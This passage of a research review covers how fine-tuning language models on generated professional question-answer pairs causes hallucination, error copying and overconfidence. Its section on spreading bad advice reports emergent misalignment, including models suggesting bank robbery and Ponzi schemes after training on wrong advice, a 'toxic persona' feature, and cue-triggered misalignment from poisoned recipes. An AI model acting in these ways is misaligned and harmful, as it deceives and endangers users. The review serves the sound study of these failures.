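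The evidence against the capacity explanation is strong, but the evidence against the behavioural explanation is weaker, because a model could learn to guess about anything that looks like a place name and treat strings beginning with "Loc_" differently. The invented facts also all concerned one relation, the country a place is in, whereas Gekhman and colleagues had found damage across different relations. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that weren't based on what it knew. Kaplan and colleagues accept that the three explanations can all be true.

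### How the damage spreads

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model from scratch on biographies of invented people. As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make overconfident predictions about people not in its training data. When the team fine-tuned it on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back in reduced the final loss but did not prevent the early collapse.

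In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the harm appeared late in training. Zucchet and colleagues' results may differ because most of Gekhman and colleagues' datasets included known facts from the start, or because Zucchet and colleagues used a much smaller model.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the facts about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions. In some runs, all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute concerned people who were not in the earlier training data. The model's accuracy on that attribute then fell by more than half for people in that earlier data.

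How the unknown facts were distributed mattered more than how many there were. Accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts dominated, as long as the training set kept some known facts about the same attribute. When the team removed those known facts, even a few unknown ones did severe harm. A developer who adds a block of question-answer pairs on a topic completely unfamiliar to the model may therefore do more damage than the block's size suggests.

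The errors spread mainly through shared wording. Dang and colleagues varied the wording and the meaning of their reasoning questions separately. Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy by 16.6% on questions with similar wording and a different meaning, but by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words.

Something similar seems to happen with ordinary instruction data. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), expert raters examined 1,000 hallucinated phrases from fine-tuned models and traced an average of 87% to the fine-tuning data. The models reused words from training answers where they did not belong. This happened with every dataset the researchers tested, regardless of its quality.

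The two 2025 studies reach different conclusions about where in the model the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues attribute it to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. As their model learned unknown facts, its attention to the person's name in the question fell and its errors rose. Penalizing changes in attention reduced the errors. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention was very stable, and they reproduced the collapse in a toy network without attention. They attribute the damage to the feed-forward layers, which earlier research had identified as a store of facts. The question is still open, because penalizing changes in attention may also slow the learning of new facts, which would reduce the damage wherever it occurs.

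### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A model that gives advice will also get questions whose answers it never learned. It should decline those, but ordinary fine-tuning rarely trains it to do so. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the usual method makes a model complete every response without letting it express uncertainty.

As a simple correction, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer to every Unknown question in the half-Unknown training set with "I don't know". The model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and extended training no longer reduced it. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% before. That may be a good trade-off in medical advice, where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

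Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to long answers in *Stick to What You Know*. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 prompts from a crowdsourced set of conversations. A second model split each training answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its five questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims met this test. The second model rewrote the training answers to leave out the other factual claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained.

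The team then asked the model for biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the model's claims. After fine-tuning on the rewritten answers, the figure was 56.2%, but refusals rose from 4 to 252 and supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. On a test with made-up concepts, the model fine-tuned on the rewritten answers declined 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51%, but 37% of its refusals were to questions it could have answered.

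Another experiment varied only the share of factual claims in the training answers that were known. When none were known, 39.1% of the claims in the biographies were supported. The figure was 39.5% when half were known and 51.8% when all were. This does not look like the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found, though the two studies measured different things. It suggests that removing only some of the unknown claims may do little to reduce unsupported claims.

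### Remedies

The remedies differ mainly in whether the model still learns the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues compared several of them on Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |

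**Early stopping** is the easiest remedy and is not in the table. It preserved about four points of accuracy in Gekhman and colleagues' half-Unknown set and almost twelve in the set with only Unknown facts (37.5% with early stopping, 25.8% without). It works because training ends before the model has learned most of the new facts, so it does not help a developer who wants to teach them.

A fixed number of epochs is not a reliable safeguard. Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, but Kaplan and colleagues found that it peaked after one or two. Dang and colleagues found severe damage after three epochs, the number used for TrafficSafetyGPT. A developer has to monitor accuracy on questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

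**Removing unknown facts** gives the best protection in the table, but someone must first find out what the model knows. It can also lower accuracy. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, training on HighlyKnown facts alone reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones from about 15% to 5%. Gekhman and colleagues got their best overall result from MaybeKnown facts (43.6%, against 40.5% for HighlyKnown ones), so a filter should not keep only the best-known facts.

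As a compromise, Dang and colleagues suggest saving some known facts for the end of training. When the last 20% of the training data consisted of known facts, the model's accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing in the same examples at random worked less well.

**Training only the attention layers**, with the other weights frozen, lets the model learn the form of the answers. In tests by Kaplan and colleagues, the model learned almost none of the new facts and kept nearly all the old ones. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, they had to restrict training further, to one of the several weight matrices inside the attention layers. They did not test training only the last two layers, the method used for TrafficSafetyGPT.

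LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, gave only modest protection.

**Self-distillation** is the most useful option if the new facts matter. The developer first fine-tunes the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the format, and saves a frozen copy. Training then continues on all the facts with a combined loss:

L = L_task + λ × D

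L_task is the ordinary loss on the training answers. D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A higher λ protects old facts better but slows the learning of new ones. Because the program calculates D on the same training examples, the developer does not need the original pre-training data.

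With λ at 1, held-out accuracy fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 points under standard fine-tuning. Keeping the weights themselves close to their earlier values worked much less well and gave a final accuracy of 80.9%. In the two larger models, final accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower with self-distillation than with training on known facts alone.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried these methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set. Accuracy on known facts peaked at 86.9% and then fell to 79.5% under standard fine-tuning. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. A model judge preferred the self-distilled model's responses to the reference answers 52.3% of the time, about as often as the standard model's (50.5%). It preferred the attention-only model's responses 47.2% of the time.

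Standard fine-tuning did less harm on this more realistic data. The model started at about 82% and ended less than three points worse, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions.

### From encyclopedic facts to professional rules

Almost all of this evidence concerns encyclopedic facts with short answers. The nearest medical test is in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), where researchers fine-tuned three models to describe medical terms and checked their claims against Wikipedia. For Mistral 7B, Wikipedia supported 34.6% of the claims before fine-tuning and 56.8% after training on the Wikipedia text for 500 other terms. When the model was instead trained on its own descriptions, keeping only the claims rated true based on its internal activations, the figure was 68.8%. The three results ranked in the same order for the other two models.

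So correct but unfamiliar text helped less than text that matched what the model had already learned. The unfamiliar text still helped, partly because the answers shrank from about 66 claims to 9. The filter also mattered, since Mistral reached only 41.1% when claims from its own descriptions were kept at random. The test used 100 terms and did not include advice to patients. The successful pairs also came from the model itself, whereas most specialist advisers learn from a different and usually stronger teacher model. A stronger teacher is likely to write facts that the student has not learned, even if all are correct.

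The following is inference. If interference works the same way for professional knowledge, the facts most at risk are those a model represents similarly, which could include drugs with similar names, neighbouring sections of a statute, or the speed limits of different states. The findings on shared wording are also concerning because generated pairs often repeat the same few question patterns. But professional rules have conditions and exceptions, unlike a fact about a capital city, and none of these experiments tested whether a model loses those in the same way.

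In the German statute experiment by Bashir and colleagues, fine-tuning on plain generated pairs made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate. This may be because the pairs contained facts that were new to the model, but poor pairs or a change in answer style could also explain it. The team did not test what the model knew beforehand.

Current models are also larger and go through more stages of training. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that fine-tuning alone and reinforcement learning alone each increased hallucination in reasoning models, while fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced it. Dang and colleagues confirmed their key results on a model with 32 billion parameters, but none of these studies involved fine-tuning a leading commercial model. Such models have probably already learned more of the standard rules in medicine and law, so the fine-tuning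 data would contain fewer unfamiliar facts that could cause hallucination. Local rules and recent changes would remain a problem.

Developers can check for this damage in their own field. *KaFT* (2025) describes how to test a model's knowledge before fine-tuning by giving it medical exam questions with three solved examples in the prompt. A developer could set aside the questions that the model answers reliably and ask them again after fine-tuning. Any wrong answers would then be hallucinations in Kaplan and colleagues' sense.

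## Wrong answers copied from the training data

A wrong training answer does harm more directly than an unfamiliar correct one, because the model learns to repeat it. The harm a generated dataset does depends on what share of its question-answer pairs are wrong and how many wrong pairs a model can be trained on before its advice gets worse. Researchers have measured the share of wrong pairs in small audits of real datasets. They have studied the effect of wrong pairs on advice mostly by using deliberately wrong data.

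### How often generated pairs are wrong

The most detailed recent audit comes from medicine. *StethoLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about recordings of heart and lung sounds. Language models such as GPT-4o wrote 77,027 question-answer pairs from labels, such as the diagnosis and the recording location on the chest, for 16,125 recordings. One author with clinical training checked 70 pairs, ten for each of seven kinds of task, and judged 56 of them (80%) fully consistent with the labels.

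Of the other 14 answers, 11 added medical interpretation that the labels did not support, two added sounds that the labels did not list, and one contradicted the labels. The contradictory answer suggested valve disease in a patient whose record listed no murmur. Accuracy was lower on more open questions. Nine of ten answers were accurate when the task was to detect a sound, but six of ten were accurate when it was to list possible diagnoses. People mostly ask an adviser open questions, so the lower figure is more relevant, but ten question-answer pairs are far too few to estimate it precisely.

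Even based on all 70 pairs, the true share of accurate answers in the full set could plausibly be from 69% to 88%. The three most serious pairs, which contain an invented sound or a contradiction, make up 4% of the sample. At that rate, the full set would contain about 3,300 such pairs.

The reviewer compared the answers with the labels but not with the recordings, so this check did not cover unsupported claims about the sounds. The models that wrote the answers had no access to the recordings, yet many of their answers give the sound as the reason for a diagnosis. In one printed test pair, the reference answer is that the patient probably has covid-19, based on the sound of the exhalation. StethoLM, which had learned from answers like this, gave almost the same one. The diagnosis may well be right, since it probably came from a laboratory test linked to the recording, but nobody had established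 that it could be heard in this patient's breath.

Two other medical audits found similar additions. For *Language Models as Semantic Teachers* (2025), a pulmonologist read 50 generated reports on heart and lung recordings. All 50 agreed with the source data, but six (12%) included details that the data did not support. *DR.EHR* (Zhao, Ying and colleagues, 2025) used a small Llama model to list the diseases, procedures and drugs relevant to passages from hospital records. One M.D. candidate checked the lists for 50 passages and accepted 709 of 831 items (85%). Most of the rejected items were irrelevant to the passage. The listed items were search terms, so the 85% figure is only a rough guide to errors in advice.

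In these audits, when a teacher model had a source in its prompt, its answers seldom contradicted the source but fairly often added claims that were not in it. The German inheritance answer that went beyond section 857 is one example. Because such additions are often true, the false ones are hard to spot.

Results in law vary more. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), researchers inspected 50 training problems that a model had annotated. One was unanswerable because the raw data lacked information, and the model's own errors were all minor. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview a much harder task, which was to write questions on German statutes whose answers depend on the date of the events. Legal experts accepted only 312 of 697 question-answer pairs (45%). Legal error was just one of four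 grounds for rejection, so this figure does not measure how many answers got the law right.

In one of Prior and colleagues' examples, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful then, but would have been lawful after the law changed that August. A training pair that left out the date would be wrong for some drivers.

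For traffic, the closest figure comes from *GeoDrive-Bench*, the set of driving questions from six countries. Automatic filtering left 5,873 pairs. An audit by a model judge and a human review then cut these to 5,053, so about 14% failed. The remaining errors came mostly from misread details in the pictures and less often from a misapplied rule, so the rate might be lower for questions without pictures.

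Some audits use too few samples or reviewers to reveal much. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) trains medical models partly on generated pairs, and physicians reviewed three sample pairs for each prompt template. If a fifth of a template's answers were wrong, a random sample of three would contain no wrong answer about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A single legal expert validated the GPT-4 pairs in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), and the paper acknowledges that this rules out measuring agreement between reviewers.

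Human-written answers also contain errors. *From Query to Counsel* (2026) reports many flawed answers in the test set of LawBench, a legal benchmark that took its question-answer pairs from real consultation websites. Some reached the wrong legal conclusion, and others were based on a misreading of the statute.

Results in older audits ranged from 58% correct answers in Self-Instruct to 49 out of 50 in AlpaCare. The rate depends so much on the task, the teacher model and the source that a developer cannot assume the rate from another dataset applies to their own.

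### What a model learns from a mixture of right and wrong answers

Suppose a training set contains many versions of the same question. A share q of the answers are right, and the rest are all wrong in the same way. If the model gives the right answer a probability p, the average loss is

L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The training loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training data. If a fifth of the answers to a question are wrong, a fully trained model would give the right answer a probability of 0.8. If the program always picks the most probable answer, users never see the error. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, about one user in five gets a wrong answer.

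Scattered errors do less harm in this simple case, because each wrong answer gets only a small share of the probability. A false claim that a teacher model repeats in hundreds of pairs is therefore more dangerous than hundreds of unrelated errors.

Real training differs from this outline because the model can already give many of the right answers and rarely reaches the lowest possible loss. Research on classifiers still fits the outline. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes work by Rolnick and colleagues in which large networks learned the right categories even when wrong labels outnumbered correct ones, although they needed more data. It also cites a comparison by Li and Sen, who found that wrong labels hurt fine-tuned language models more than bad grammar or typing errors did.

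### GPT-4o trained on 10% to 90% wrong answers

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law. Between 10% and 90% of the answers in each set were correct. The errors were obvious in some sets and subtle in others, but the coding sets had only obvious errors. Each model was trained for one pass through its data, and a model judge then graded its answers to generated questions from the same field.

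The most heavily corrupted models gave bad advice of the kind they had seen in training. After training on legal data in which most answers were obviously wrong, GPT-4o told a driver arrested for drink-driving in Rhode Island that a first offence might bring only a warning or a small fine, with no risk to the licence. After training on data in which most answers were subtly wrong, it said that American patents go to the first person to invent, a rule the United States has abandoned.

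The table below shows how many answers, out of about 100, the judge rated dangerous or harmful for models trained on obvious errors.

| Wrong answers in the training set | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72 | 71 | 87 |
| 75% | 51 | 51 | 37 |
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the abstract, 10% to 25% wrong data dramatically degrades performance in the field, but the results section calls the effect of the same amounts insignificant. For dangerous answers, the figures support the results section. This is also true in coding, where the share of poor or dangerous answers was 4% for the untuned model, 3% with 10% wrong data and 5% with 25%.

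Fine-tuning lowered the quality of good answers. The judge rated 89 of GPT-4o's finance answers excellent before fine-tuning, but only 16 after fine-tuning on data with 10% obvious errors. The number fell from 92 to 42 in health and from 78 to 9 in law. The errors are probably not the main cause, because the numbers were almost the same with 25% errors (14, 44 and 5). Fine-tuning itself is a more likely cause, perhaps because the training answers were plainer than the ones GPT-4o normally gives. Fine-tuning a model on entirely correct data would have tested this, but no such run was done. The point marked "100% correct" in the graphs is GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

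Subtle errors seemed to do less harm. When 75% of the training answers were subtly wrong, the judge rated 6% of finance answers, 20% of health answers and 9% of legal answers dangerous. When 50% were, it rated none dangerous. But a model judge is more likely to miss a subtle error than an obvious one, and no expert checked its grades. Ouyang and colleagues also set the models to always give their most probable answer, which, as the loss formula suggests, can hide wrong answers that a model has learned but ranks second.

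The paper contains mistakes that make it hard to rely on. It says in one place that three experts labelled the training answers and in another that the labels came from OpenAI. The table of harmful behaviour for the health models repeats the finance figures exactly. Several models with no poor or dangerous answers have an alignment score of 0%, although the other rows imply it should be 100%.

Ouyang and Jin work for Invisible Technologies, whose funding announcement (Invisible Technologies, 2025) lists human feedback, annotation and validation among the company's products. SiliconANGLE's *AI data provider Invisible raises $100M at $2B+ valuation* (2025) describes it as a provider of training data. The company therefore benefits when developers worry about data quality. This is a reason to trust the paper's tables over its abstract, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the paper's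 advice to avoid unnecessary fine-tuning would not obviously bring in business.

### Wrong advice that spreads to other topics

Ouyang and colleagues also asked their models questions from outside the training field. One model, trained mostly on wrong financial advice, recommended pouring water on a pan of burning oil, which would spread the fire. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts to behave harmfully in general. Betley and colleagues had reported this effect earlier in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code.

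In a more careful test with advice at OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The team then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and asked them 44 questions chosen to draw out harmful behaviour.

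The copies trained on wrong answers showed misalignment in every field, while those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Both groups trained on the same questions, so the wrong answers must have caused the misalignment. Ouyang and colleagues' experiment lacks this comparison.

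Almost a quarter of the test questions concerned health, which is close to the training topic, so the results for car maintenance and law are better evidence of spread than those for health.

Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. Part of the difference may come from the grading, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which were graded as incoherent rather than misaligned. The finding is still worrying because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

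Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues propose an explanation based on pre-training, in which a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice. Shifting towards such a character therefore lowers the loss on all the wrong answers at once, but it also affects the model's answers on other topics.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, to find features that became more active after GPT-4o was trained on wrong answers. One of them, called the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned copies reduced them.

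The team then mixed right and wrong answers in sets of 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared at 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5%, a level at which the behavioural test still showed no misalignment.

Ouyang and colleagues found no such behaviour in finance or law, even with 50% wrong answers. Both teams used GPT-4o and datasets of the same size, so it is hard to explain why their results differ. The difference may come from the field or from how each team produced its wrong answers. The obvious comparison is between the two teams' health results, but Ouyang and colleagues' table gives the finance figures in place of the health ones.

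OpenAI's team also found that the general misbehaviour is easy to reverse. In a copy trained on insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misbehaviour, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the copy retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A model can pass a test of its general behaviour and still give the wrong answers it learned in the field it was trained on.

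### Which wrong answers do the most damage

In September 2026, researchers at EleutherAI, a group that studies open models, tested whether all wrong examples contribute equally. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on OpenAI's sets of wrong advice about cars, careers and education. They then estimated the influence of each example m:

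influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓₘ

Here φ measures how strongly the model tends to give misaligned answers, and ℓₘ is the loss on example m. The gradient ∇ is the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest, and H describes the curvature of the total loss. Training on an example lowers its loss, so it moves the weights against ∇ℓₘ. The influence is positive if that movement raises φ.

The team checked these estimates by removing examples and retraining, with 12 runs for each test. After training on all the wrong career advice, about 45% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the advice barely changed this. Removing the least influential fifth raised the rate to almost 55%, so the examples do differ in influence, but removing the most influential fifth lowered it only to about 40%, which left most of the problem in place.

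A random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, was enough to produce roughly the full effect. All of these examples had wrong answers. In OpenAI's mixed sets, a similar number of wrong answers among about 5,700 correct ones caused no visible misalignment in GPT-4o. Correct answers seem to reduce the effect, though the use of different models may also explain part of the difference.

Paulo and colleagues could not establish what makes an example influential. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that subtle errors do slightly more harm, although OpenAI compared whole datasets, not single examples. The ranking of examples also differed between models, and filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama generally worked less well than using OLMo's own scores.

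*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that wrong medical, financial and sports advice causes more misalignment than insecure code, and tests whether this is partly because people phrase questions on those subjects as requests for advice. The researchers changed the format of the prompts in three datasets, kept the content the same, and found that format alone can greatly affect the amount of misalignment. This is relevant to training data for an adviser, which consist largely of requests for advice.

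### Deliberate errors and ordinary ones

The wrong answers in these experiments differ from those in an ordinary generated set. OpenAI's team prompted GPT-4o to answer incorrectly, and many of the obvious errors were cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. A developer making an ordinary set prompts the teacher model to answer correctly, so the errors are usually fewer and less consistent, and many resemble the unsupported additions in the StethoLM audit. The experiments therefore do not measure how often ordinary pairs are wrong, and their thresholds of 25%, 50% or 75% are not safe limits.

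An appendix to OpenAI's study contains the closest evidence on ordinary errors. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on naturally poor answers to mathematics questions, on insecure code from real projects, and on a general question-answer set with defects such as missing context. While the models remained coherent, less than 1% of their answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. Misalignment rose when the models became incoherent, but this also happened after training on good human data.

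That result is reassuring about general misbehaviour, but it does not show that the models' answers stayed correct, because the test covered malicious, illegal or unethical answers, not mathematical mistakes. None of the datasets was specific to medicine or law. People had also written the answers, whereas a teacher model that generates them may repeat the same mistake many times.

Errors that cluster in one subject are harder to find. For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers generated 3,000 fish recipes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained on mixtures of the two gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, whatever the proportions. They did give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to the poisoned recipes, and did so more often as the share of those recipes rose.

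If a teacher model is reliable on most subjects but wrong about one group of drugs or one state's traffic law, the training set it generates could accidentally have its errors concentrated in that subject. Such errors would probably not make a model trained on the set malicious, but a test with few questions on that subject could easily miss them. A developer therefore needs enough test questions on each subject the model gives advice about.

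## Confident tone and the record of specialised models

People are more likely to check an answer that sounds unsure. Fine-tuning on professional question-answer pairs tends to remove that tone, because almost all the training answers sound equally sure and the model learns to write every answer that way, including the wrong ones. Most comparisons since 2025 found that models trained for medicine were no safer in medicine than general ones, though many people expect them to be. Some of these comparisons set small medical models against much larger general ones.

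### Why a model learns tone first

The training loss counts every token of an answer, and the tokens that carry an expert's tone recur throughout the training set. If every answer in a set of 5,000 pairs opens with a firm statement and ends with a recommendation, each pass through the data pushes the model towards that form 5,000 times, while the maximum dose of a particular drug may appear in only one pair. Pre-training also included textbooks, court judgments and clinical guidelines, so the model can already write in their style and only has to do so more often. It may have to learn the dose from scratch, which is slow, as the experiments on unfamiliar facts showed.

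The pairs also don't record the teacher model's confidence in its answers. A teacher model can write the same sentence whether it has learned the rule or is guessing, and the student model learns from both in the same way.

### The imitation experiments of 2023

By early 2023, several teams had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, mainly on conversations that ChatGPT's users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

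The factual tests gave a different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, from the 2024 version of the paper by Gudibande and colleagues. ChatGPT scored 31.

| LLaMA model | Before fine-tuning | After broad ChatGPT data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on the broad data changed LLaMA's tone quickly and its layout more slowly. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers authoritative in tone before fine-tuning and 99% after training on 20 million tokens, the smallest amount for which the researchers give a figure. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before training, 50% after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. The last figure left little room for improvement, since two separate answers from ChatGPT itself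 matched in this way 83% of the time.

In one printed example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain how one machine-learning method, actor-critic, improves on an older one called REINFORCE. Both answers have an opening summary, a list of differences and a closing paragraph. ChatGPT correctly explains that actor-critic adds a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. The imitation model's answer says that REINFORCE has a separate critic for every action, when it has none. A crowd worker who did not know the subject could easily have rated the two answers equal.

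The drop from 17 to 10 does not prove that the model lost knowledge, because the test accepts only answers that match the reference exactly, and a model trained on chat tends to write longer ones. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. Still, factual accuracy improved with a larger starting model but not with more of the broad data.

The targeted data is much closer to what developers of specialist advisers use. The team took ten question-answer pairs of the same kind as the test, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and had it write about 6,000 more. Training on these closed 5 of the 14 points between the smaller model and ChatGPT, and 7 of the 11 points between the larger model and ChatGPT. These gains count in favour of generated data, though some of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in a few words. The test questions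 were also of exactly the type the training covered, and members of the public asking for advice cannot be relied on to keep to that type.

These models are now very old, and a developer today would start from a far more capable one, but the weakness of the ratings is still relevant. The medical model AlpaCare showed the same split between a model judge's ratings and exam scores.

### Measuring confidence

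A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers measure confidence by the probability the model assigns to its answer, or by asking it to state a percentage. Tone is separate from both measures, so a model can write "the limit is 50 km/h" just as firmly at a probability of 0.55 as at 0.99, and a driver reading the answer doesn't see the probability.

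The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A program sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, a_b is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and c_b is their average confidence.

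Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions on traffic law. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.20 in the first bin and matches it in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, or 12%. Someone who acts only on the high-confidence answers would expect three of the 60 to be wrong, but 15 are.

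A low ECE does not make the confidence useful. This adviser is right 69% of the time. If it reported 69% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but the confidence would not show which answers to check. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, which is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. An AUROC of 50% means the confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

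### What fine-tuning does to calibration

Minimising the training loss encourages overconfidence. Suppose a model already gives the correct answer to a training question a probability of 0.8. That answer still adds 0.22 to the loss, and raising its probability to 0.99 cuts this to 0.01. The model becomes more confident but no more accurate on the question, because its answer was already correct.

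Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) saw this pattern in Llama 3 8B in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*. When they trained the model on facts it already knew, its accuracy on test questions stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. When they trained it on facts it didn't know, accuracy and confidence rose together.

This conflicts with the advice on hallucination. Training on known facts protects the facts a model has already stored, because unfamiliar ones interfere with them, but according to these experiments it also makes the model overconfident. Removing some known examples is not a dependable fix, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one test and worsened it on another.

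Their own remedy keeps all the examples and treats the known ones differently:

L = L_task + I × α × L_cal

L_task is the ordinary loss. I is 1 if the model's loss on the example is already below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A loss below the threshold is treated as a sign that the model has already learned the answer. L_cal penalizes excessive confidence, and α sets the strength of that penalty. After standard fine-tuning, the ECE on five tests of general reasoning and reading ranged from 9.5% to 20.5%. With the best version of the remedy for each test, it ranged from 1.0% to 7.0%, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

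Calibration was worse on subjects outside the training data. Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned in the standard way on elementary science questions, had an ECE of 11.2% on new questions of that kind and 23.4% on psychology questions. The remedy reduced the psychology figure to 9.5%. A model trained to give advice on road signs will eventually be asked about insurance, so a developer who measures calibration only on questions like the training pairs could badly underestimate the model's calibration error.

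For medicine, the closest comparison is in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026), which tested the general Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text, on terms from patients' records. When asked to choose the right definition of a term from five, the general model got 76.1% right and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference too small to show which is better. When asked whether a term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand, the general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

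UltraMedical was overconfident on both tasks, mostly in the answers it gave with the highest confidence. In the jargon task, it got 368 items wrong that the general model got right. In 367 of them, it labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon.

The researchers then measured how much each internal part contributed to each model's output. Mostly the same parts mattered in both models, but those that made the answer "jargon" more likely had more influence in UltraMedical. Reducing the weight of these parts raised its accuracy to 56.1% without retraining. This fits the idea that medical fine-tuning changed how the model tends to answer more than it changed the model's knowledge, although the method detects only direct contributions to the output. Keng and Sun also caution that UltraMedical's data and training procedure could explain the difference. They tried to train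 a cleaner comparison model but could not get one good enough to use. The experiment also tested only the identification of jargon, which is quite a different task from advising a patient.

*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a larger gap on questions about medical images. A medical version of the model LLaVA had an average ECE of 44.28%, compared with 27.68% for Molmo, a general model of the same size. The two have different base models, so fine-tuning may not be the cause. More troubling, the medical model's AUROC was 49.48%, which means its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

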